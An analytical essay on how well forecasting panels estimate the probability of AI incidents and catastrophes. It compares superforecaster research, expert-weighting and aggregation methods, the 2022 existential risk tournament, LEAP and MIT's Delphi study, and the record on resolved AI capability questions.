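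*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes gains of roughly 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to more engaging ways of working, in teams or prediction markets, and a gain of 35% to the algorithm that combined the forecasts. These gains can't be added together because each has its own baseline. For example, the 10% for training is relative to untrained forecasters, while the 35% is relative to a plain average of the forecasts.

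Of the project's best combined daily forecasts, 86.2% were on the correct side of 50%. This measure would be a poor guide to skill on rare AI incidents, because someone who always forecast 0% would score at least as well.

Better methods can also score worse on a single question. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone. Lowering the forecast had been reasonable, but it made scores worse when the unlikely event occurred.

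### Superforecasters and the test for luck

At the end of each year, the project moved the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams. The first 60 superforecasters, five from each condition (including the prediction markets), formed five teams of twelve. *Book Review* (2016), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex about Tetlock's book on superforecasters, objects that the top 2% is a cut-off, not a natural division between two kinds of people, so forecasters who just missed it were probably about as good as those who just made it.

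A high score in one year could be luck. If it was, the same people should drift back towards the average the next year, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between people's scores in successive years is r. Then

expected score next year = r × score this year

with both scores measured in standard deviations from the average. The top 2% start about 2.4 standard deviations better than average. If scores are pure luck, r is 0 and the group should fall back to the average. If r is 0.5, it should keep an advantage of 1.2 standard deviations, and only if r is 1 should it keep the whole 2.4.

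In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report that superforecasters stayed accurate for two years in a row, with no regression to the mean in the second year. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes some regression in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, with roughly 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. If luck alone decided who reached the top 2%, only about 2% of them would have stayed there.

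Luck alone therefore can't explain the first-year scores. But the absence of regression to the mean doesn't prove that those scores were all skill, because the project changed the superforecasters' circumstances when it selected them. They gained a flattering title and eleven capable teammates. Mellers and colleagues compare the elite teams to a "steroid injection". A boost from the new teams could have hidden a decline caused by luck running out. The project could have separated the two effects by leaving a random half of the top performers in ordinary teams, but it moved all sixty to elite teams.

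Superforecasters also put in more effort, making 7.8 forecasts per question on average, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. Scores covered every day a question was open, so frequent updating improved them. But updating can't explain the whole advantage, because superforecasters already scored 0.25 in the first week, when trained ordinary teams scored 0.40. Their first-week forecasts were about as accurate as the last-week forecasts of untrained people working alone. AI Impacts also reports that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other forecasters were 100 days ahead. That comparison must rest on a minority of the questions, since those in the first two years stayed open for only 102 days on average.

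The superforecasters were better calibrated than the others, but much of their advantage lay in discrimination, which no later adjustment could have supplied.

An organiser without past scores has to look for other signs of ability. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, found that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the strongest behavioural sign was how often people updated their forecasts. An organiser can observe this within weeks, long before most questions resolve. But forecasters who know that the organiser is counting updates can make trivial ones.

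The evidence that superforecasters beat specialists is weaker than their reputation suggests. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* disputes the popular claim that superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts by 30%. The study behind that claim compared a forecasting project's best aggregation method with a prediction market of analysts, so part of the gap came from how the forecasts were combined. When both groups used a prediction market, they did about equally well. In the best study the review found, forecasters and health professionals also performed similarly. These results are a reason to recruit both generalists with good forecasting records and people who know the AI systems when estimating the probability of AI incidents.

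### Calibration practice

Organisers can also have forecasters practise on questions with known answers. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a computer game that the funder commissioned to train its staff in calibration and later released to the public.

In a typical exercise of this kind, a player answers factual questions, such as which of two cities is larger, and states how confident she is in each answer. After a few dozen answers, the program groups them by confidence and shows how many in each group were right. If only 75% of the answers she gave 90% confidence were right, she learns that her stated confidence should have been nearer 75%. She then tries again with new questions. This cycle takes minutes, whereas feedback on a single forecast about next year's AI incidents takes a year.

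The exercise works well for probabilities in the middle of the scale and poorly for small ones. If a player's "70%" answers are right only half the time, then in 50 such answers she expects 35 correct and gets about 25, a gap that is easy to notice. If the events she calls 1% happen 3% of the time, then in 50 such cases she expects 0.5 events and gets 1.5 on average. But there is a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) that none happens, in which case the feedback gives her no reason to raise her estimate. A session of ordinary length therefore gives players little information about their calibration below about 5%.

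The Good Judgment Project's data have a related weakness. Calibration was good overall but worst for forecasts of complete certainty. Forecasts of 100% made early in the period a question was open came true only about 70% of the time, and even those from the last fifth of that period came true about 90% of the time. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues measured calibration by grouping forecasts into bins about five percentage points wide. This treats forecasts of 0.1% and 2% as the same, although they imply very different risks of a catastrophe.

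### Weighting experts by test questions

If some experts are better calibrated than others, an organiser might give their forecasts more weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for doing this, the "classical model", which engineers and scientists use to estimate quantities they have little data on. Each expert first answers test questions about her field, called seed questions. The organiser knows the answers, or will soon, but the expert doesn't. For AI incidents, a seed question might ask how many entries the AI Incident Database added in a particular month.

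For each quantity the expert gives three values: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, to which she has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the ranges in about those proportions. The model measures the mismatch as

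I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that she assigned to range i and sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in it. Her calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch over N questions. It comes from comparing 2N·I with a standard statistical distribution, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Take two invented experts and 20 seed questions, for which the ideal split is 1, 9, 9 and 1.

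| Expert | True answers in each range | Mismatch I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.044 | 0.62 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.511 | 0.00014 |

B is overconfident, since half the answers fell outside ranges that should have held 90% of them. The model weights each expert by the product of their calibration score and an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrow ranges. B's calibration score is more than 4,000 times lower than A's, which is too large a gap for narrow ranges to make up. Experts below a chosen calibration threshold get no weight, and the final estimate is a weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions.

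Weighting makes sense if skill on the seed questions carries over to the question of interest. The main statistical danger is that, with only 10 or 20 seed questions, the weights partly reflect luck. Critics of the early evidence, notably the decision analyst Robert Clemen in 2008, objected that studies had often used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Abigail Colson and Cooke addressed this in a 2017 analysis of 33 studies by setting the weights on some seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration and information. But their advantage came from narrower estimates, and equal weights did better on calibration alone.

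The Good Judgment Project offers indirect support for giving some forecasters more weight than others. Its winning algorithm gave more weight to people with a record of accuracy or effort, but it also favoured recent forecasts and adjusted the average, so the weights alone may not explain its success. For AI incidents, moderate weights seem wiser than discarding most of a panel. The seed questions available for scoring forecasters concern common events, and an expert who accurately predicts next month's entries in an incident database may have no special insight into a disaster that has never happened. Some forecasters may even have earned the best scores on common events by dismissing rare ones.

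### Combining the forecasts

Even with equal weights, the organiser must choose a formula for combining the forecasts, and the choice matters a great deal when the probabilities are small. Suppose three forecasters give an AI catastrophe probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle forecast | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Cube root of the product of the odds, converted back to a probability | 1.03% |
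| Arithmetic mean | (0.1 + 1 + 10) / 3 | 3.7% |

The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so the three forecasts have odds of about 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.1111. Their product is 0.00000112, its cube root is 0.0104, and odds of 0.0104 correspond to a probability of 1.03%.

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the three forecasters has the correct model of the risk and nobody can tell which. Each is then correct with probability one third, so the overall chance of the catastrophe is the average of their forecasts. But the highest forecast dominates the mean. Here the 10% forecast makes up 90% of the total, so the mean is badly wrong if that forecaster is careless or wants attention.

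The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who have seen much the same evidence and whose errors are proportional, so that a forecast is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Very low forecasts influence it greatly. If the lowest forecast were 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the result would fall tenfold, to about 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean would stay close to 3.7%. A single forecast of 0% would make the result 0%.

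A median is the safest choice for an open website where the organiser knows little about the participants, because a few extreme forecasts barely affect it. But it ignores how strongly a minority disagrees. If the person at 10% moved to 60% after discovering a serious flaw in a model, the median would still be 1%. An organiser who has to publish a single number for a rare catastrophe should therefore publish the individual forecasts with it, or at least their range.

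The Good Judgment Project's algorithm went a step further. As Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues describe it, it averaged the forecasts on the scale of log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, and applied an exponent that it estimated from past results:

combined odds = (geometric mean of odds)ᵃ

If a is greater than 1, the formula pushes the result towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremizing. They do this because people may hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose three people start from 50% and each finds a separate clue that raises her forecast to 70%. Someone who had all three clues would be at about 93%, so an average of 70% understates what the group knows.

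The same adjustment can cause large errors for rare events. An exponent of 1.5 moves a forecast of 70% only to 78%, but it moves the 1.03% in the example to 0.11%, almost a tenfold cut. Whether that cut is justified depends on the base rate. Suppose the base rate for an incident is 0.1%, and three people each find independent evidence that raises their forecast to 1%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about ten, so together they multiply the odds by about a thousand, and the correct forecast is close to 50%. Extremizing away from 50% would instead move the combined forecast below 1%.

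Real forecasters mostly read the same news, so their evidence is seldom this independent. AI Impacts notes that the value of extremizing depends on how diverse the group is, and that forecasters dispute its use. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) proposes that simple averaging is enough if forecasters disagree mainly because of random error, but that if they hold different information, it is better to measure how far each has moved from the base rate. AI catastrophes have no agreed base rate, so there is little reason to forecast them with an extremizing exponent estimated on elections and border clashes.

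### Technical subjects, long horizons and small probabilities

US intelligence agencies chose the tournament questions, which were mostly about politics, security and economics. An AI incident may depend on how a company isolates its test systems or what permissions an agent has, and political knowledge helps little with either. Habits such as starting from a base rate and updating often should also help forecast AI incidents, but the project's experiments did not measure how much of the advantage remains when forecasters don't understand what would cause an event. Superforecasters have since answered many questions about AI, and their record on those questions is better evidence of how well they would forecast AI incidents than their record on geopolitics.

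The tournament questions also had short horizons, from a few weeks to several months according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). To study longer periods, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues went back to forecasts that experts and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where experts had no advantage over the shorter range. The nuclear result suggests that technical knowledge can improve forecasts decades ahead, but the study was small, its measure of expertise was crude, and the forecasters had little time to think. Its subjects also changed more slowly than AI does.

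Long horizons bring an arithmetic trap too. If the risk is f in each year and the years are independent, the risk over T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 1% annual risk comes to 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. Many people give almost the same answer for both periods, because they judge how dangerous something is and adjust too little for the length of the period. An organiser can catch this mistake before any outcome is known by asking each forecaster about several deadlines and comparing the answers.

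Evidence is scarcest for very small probabilities. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues excluded kinds of change with a base rate below 5% over 25 years. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10% made them less accurate, which suggests that superforecasters can reliably distinguish at least a dozen levels of probability. But a dozen levels spread evenly from 0% to 100% are about nine points apart, and the disagreement over AI catastrophe falls within the lowest one. Brier scores barely differ across that range when the event doesn't happen, so a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of ten on every such question and still qualify as a superforecaster.

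## What probabilities have forecasting panels given, and why do they differ?

Several panels have estimated the probability of AI disasters, with medians ranging from 0.0001% to 70%. Most of that range exists because the panels considered different harms and different years. But some disagreement remains between panels that considered similar harms over the same period, and the format of the questions may have caused part of it.

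### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats to humanity. Over four stages they gave probabilities, explained them in writing, discussed them in teams and revised them. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant the world's population falling below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. The last row of the table covers AI alone, and its expert figure comes only from the AI experts.

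| Median forecast by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The organisers could not pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for the distant questions they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the other participants' forecasts and earned more for coming close. Those who did this well tended to give lower risks. That would favour the low estimates if people who are good at guessing opinions were also good at foreseeing disasters, but there is little evidence of this over long periods. The superforecasters' lead in predicting forecasts also came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting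 experts. Reciprocal scoring also gives participants no reason to correct a mistake that everyone shares.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. It also reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

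A survey after the tournament suggests that superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do, rather than whether it would arrive. In the survey, 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI (roughly, AI that can fully and cheaply replace human labour) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so it went from about nine times the superforecasters' median to six times. This evidence is rough because few experts answered and the question that assumed AGI covered extinction from any cause.

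Sceptics argued that it would be very hard to kill nearly everyone. An AI would have to hunt down people in deserts, on small islands and in isolated tribes, even though they posed no threat to it, while governments used all their resources to fight back. Others replied that an AI might create new pathogens, or that people would hand it control of critical systems for efficiency. The difficulty of reaching remote people matters less for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe of that size a 2.13% chance by 2100, more than five times their figure for extinction caused by AI.

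Selection may explain some of the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI catastrophe is common in that movement. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas about the future.

Some participants also doubted how much work lay behind the numbers. One, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about a pandemic. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this participant had forgotten the details. The participant's teammates were about a dozen people, mostly identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted live calls because comment threads seemed unsuited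 to such complex subjects. A third remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. These are a few people's memories, and a few careless answers barely move a median. But if their experience was typical, it would help explain why the discussion changed so few minds.

Others suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. The background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, thought many others had treated a published estimate of 10% as the highest they could respectably give. Anchoring may have lowered some estimates and raised others. But it doesn't explain the gap between the groups well, since both had the same material and their medians still differed eightfold.

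### Fifty deaths or a tenth of humanity

The ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI harms of very different sizes. The Institute reports median probabilities of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

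Here the superforecasters were more worried than the experts, the reverse of 2022. The two results are compatible because someone can believe that a deadly AI accident is likely but that extinction is nearly impossible. Many of the superforecasters' objections in 2022 were about how hard it would be to kill billions of people.

LEAP's forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity are far lower. They are conditional forecasts, because the panel answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

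| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The Institute describes the increase as roughly fivefold. That is right for the two later deadlines, but the estimated risk by 2030 is more than twelve times higher. Faster progress may not explain all of the increase. A forecaster who imagines rapid progress may also imagine fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation, which would also raise her estimate.

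Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave government restrictions on an AI system's initial release a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the experts' median was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. These shares depend on how each expert classified catastrophes with mixed causes. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If a faulty AI warning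 led two countries into nuclear war, for example, the first group would count it as an AI catastrophe and the second might not.

### One hundred points over five levels

MIT's Delphi study produced much higher figures for the next few years. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. They answered in three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, they saw the distribution of answers and the anonymous reasons for them. In the second and third rounds, they could keep or change their earlier answers, which were already filled in. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

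The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, asked how likely each of five levels of harm was over the next five years if companies and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. The experts answered by dividing 100 points among the levels. Each level was defined for ten areas of harm, three of which are shown here.

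| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
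| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts were instructed to use the highest level that any type reached. The scale has a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", and a loss of $50 billion falls into it.

The experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average, 21.5%, was for "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that become able to cause mass harm through deception, hacking or weapons design. Weapons and cyberattacks was next at 21.0%, then concentration of power at 18.0%. In a second scenario with cost-effective safeguards, the averages for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

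The chance of at least one catastrophe is hard to estimate from these figures. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their results this way because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so a single event could fulfil two forecasts. For example, an attack with a bioweapon that an AI helped to design belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

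The study describes its results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose standard, because any estimate above about 2% is within a factor of ten of 21.5%. Earlier tournament estimates for 2030 were far lower, from 0.01% to 0.35%, but they were for events causing about 800 million deaths.

### Comparing LEAP with MIT

LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion allows a closer comparison. Assuming that such an event occurs, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035, and apparently a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. If one person held the experts' median views, that person's estimate would be

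P(event by 2031) = 0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5%

Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 17.5%, but this is only an approximation. For example, three people might give the event probabilities of 30%, 62% and 90%, and give the early date, if the event happens, probabilities of 10%, 50% and 25%. The product of the medians is 15.5%, but multiplying each person's two answers gives 3%, 31% and 22.5%, with a median of 22.5%. The Institute's summary is also not explicit that the 25% assumes the event will occur. If the 25% doesn't assume that, the estimate for 2031 is 25%.

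LEAP's estimate is hard to reconcile with MIT's. LEAP's threshold for deaths is 50 and MIT's is a million, while both studies use a $100 billion threshold for financial damage. For deaths and financial damage from a single event, LEAP's probability should therefore be at least as high as MIT's. But LEAP's experts gave about 15% to all kinds of AI accidents and attacks combined, while MIT's experts gave 21.5% to a single category.

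Deaths probably account for little of MIT's figure. LEAP's experts put the chance of 50 deaths (or the damage) by 2031 at about 15%. They put the chance of about 800 million deaths by 2030 at between 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress. If the probability falls by the same proportion each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the chance of a million deaths would be about 0.7% with slow progress and 3% with rapid progress. This interpolation is crude, but even a large error would leave these figures far below MIT's 21.5%. The rest must come from financial losses, other types of harm or differences between the two studies.

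One such difference is that MIT reports means and LEAP reports medians. If ten experts gave a catastrophe probabilities of 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 80%, the mean would be 21.5%, the same as MIT's figure for dangerous capabilities, but the median would be 10%.

The real answers were probably spread about as widely as the ten invented ones, which have a standard deviation of 24 points. MIT's 95% confidence interval for its 21.5% mean runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Up to 120 experts rated this risk, so the standard deviation of their answers was about 2.4 × √120, or 27 points. Since nobody can answer below 0%, a spread this wide around that mean implies a long tail of high answers, and the median expert may well have said something near 10%. That would bring this category below LEAP's 15%, but it would not remove the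 whole conflict, because MIT also asked about 23 other risks.

MIT also counted harms that LEAP did not. Concentration of power or false information is more likely to reach MIT's top level through political or social collapse than through a million deaths. Judging by their other answers, LEAP's experts would probably not have added much probability for such a collapse. Even with rapid AI progress, they gave only a 25% chance that at least two of eight large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Global democratic collapse by 2030 would require much more change in less time. Some of MIT's other definitions are easier to meet, however. The top level for privacy is a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy", and an expert could reasonably think that one such state would be enough.

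The financial threshold may matter more, because MIT's question did not require the harm to come from one event. Before the study began, Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. They evidently had total losses in mind, and so did some of the experts. One added up the worldwide cost of scams and found it "well above the catastrophic $20B level", although the scale set that level at $100 billion. Another asked whether to measure total harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI.

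If losses are added up over several years, $100 billion is not very much. LEAP's experts expected that, if AI progressed slowly, the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would be $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Linear interpolation between those years gives losses of about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030 in the US alone. Not all of that would be due to AI, but an expert who added up losses this way could place fraud at the catastrophic level without expecting any disaster. Most of the panel probably didn't, because fraud and scams were not among the study's five most severe risks.

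Recruitment could also have raised MIT's figures. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than their peers, and that experts may be most worried about their own specialism. The effect of recruitment seems to depend on the severity of the harm. In 2022 the AI experts' median for extinction was eight times the superforecasters', but on LEAP's question about 50 deaths the experts' median was slightly lower than the superforecasters'. MIT's threshold lies between the two, so it is unclear from these results how much the choice of experts affected MIT's figures.

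### The shape of the scale

The five-level format may have added to the gap. In experiments published in 2005, the psychologist Craig Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen found that people who divide probability among categories tend to start with an equal share for each and then adjust too little. Splitting one category into several therefore raises the total probability they give it, an effect called partition dependence. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

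An equal split over MIT's five levels gives each one 20%, close to the averages for the two risks with the highest figures. A simple model shows how the format could affect smaller estimates:

reported probability = w × 20% + (1 − w) × real belief

where w is the weight an expert gives to the equal split. With a real belief of 5% and a weight of 0.4, the expert reports 11%. The format has then lifted the risk above the 10% line that the study's headline depends on.

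The lowest levels could make this worse, because a risk that affects the whole world for five years is unlikely to cause less than $10,000 of damage. Experts may therefore have seen only the top three levels as realistic. Splitting the probability equally among those three gives a catastrophe a 33% chance.

Partition dependence explains other details less well. If every expert had split the points equally, each risk would have a 20% chance of catastrophe and a mean severity of 3.0, halfway up the scale. False information had a 12.8% chance of catastrophe and a mean severity of 3.44, and six risks had less than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Some experts gave the top level no points. One who rated discrimination put 70 points on "substantial" and 30 on "severe". Partition dependence should also pull the answers to yes-or-no questions towards 50%, yet LEAP's experts gave an AI catastrophe by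 2030 only a 0.08% chance if progress is slow.

Partition dependence is well established in general, but its effect on MIT's figures is conjecture because every expert used the same five levels. A new study could measure the effect by randomly assigning half of a panel to MIT's scale and half to a version that merges the lowest three levels into one. The definition of a catastrophe would stay the same, but an equal split across the levels would give it a probability of 33% instead of 20%. If the second group gave catastrophes a higher average probability, the format would be part of the explanation for MIT's figures.

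### Percentages and odds

In surveys of the public for the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when the organisers asked for a percentage. When they asked for odds, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, so the switch from percentages may not have caused the whole drop.

People usually see percentages between 1 and 99, in opinion polls or weather forecasts, and see long odds in lotteries. A respondent who means "possible but very unlikely" may therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds. For members of the public who have never thought about the question, neither answer is much evidence of what they believe.

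A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected a smaller one among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. One commenter objected that even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of 100, their 3% chance of extinction would become 0.03%.

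The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, so they were willing to give very small percentages. The experts' 3% is more open to doubt, because people often use percentages that low to mean "unlikely". Asking a random half of an expert panel for odds instead of percentages, while giving everyone the same examples, would show how much the 3% depends on the format.

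## How accurate have forecasters been on AI questions that have been settled?

The panels' estimates of catastrophe can't be checked for years, but many shorter-term questions about AI have been settled. Nearly all of them concern what AI systems can do, usually measured by scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Forecasters have mostly expected less progress than occurred. Few questions about harm have been settled, and accuracy on capability questions is only indirect evidence of how well people forecast harm.

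### The 2022 tournament three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. They covered weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
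|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results provide much less evidence than four independent tests would, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who foresaw that improvement would have done well on all four. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent makes all four together about 65 times likelier under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters', which overstates the evidence in the experts' favor.

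Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Experts did worse on the climate questions. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

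The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts' lead may therefore partly reflect a tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own field. This comparison is only suggestive, because the AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people.

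Participants of both kinds easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was equivalent to about the 3rd percentile among participants. Individually, they did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. For the same reason, always forecasting 0% scores well on rare AI incidents.

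The Institute also found no statistically significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. We therefore can't use the accuracy scores to judge whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% is the better estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

A weak relationship between forecasting skill and risk estimates could still exist, because luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.2 × √0.3, or 0.11. With 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.15, so the Institute could easily have missed one that small.

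### Later forecasts of capability

More recently, forecasters again underestimated AI progress. In November and December 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

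Forecasters had to predict the best score of any model, and a score they expected in 2030 was reached almost at once. One reader objected that the set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had solved one each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2's five correct answers added only two to the total. The small set does leave AI's skill uncertain, since a 95% confidence interval for five successes in 15 runs from about 15% to 58%. But the forecasts were still wrong, because the question was about the best score, even if luck contributed to it.

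LEAP's forecasts of task length also look likely to be too low. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The longest for any model was 1.5 hours when a LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

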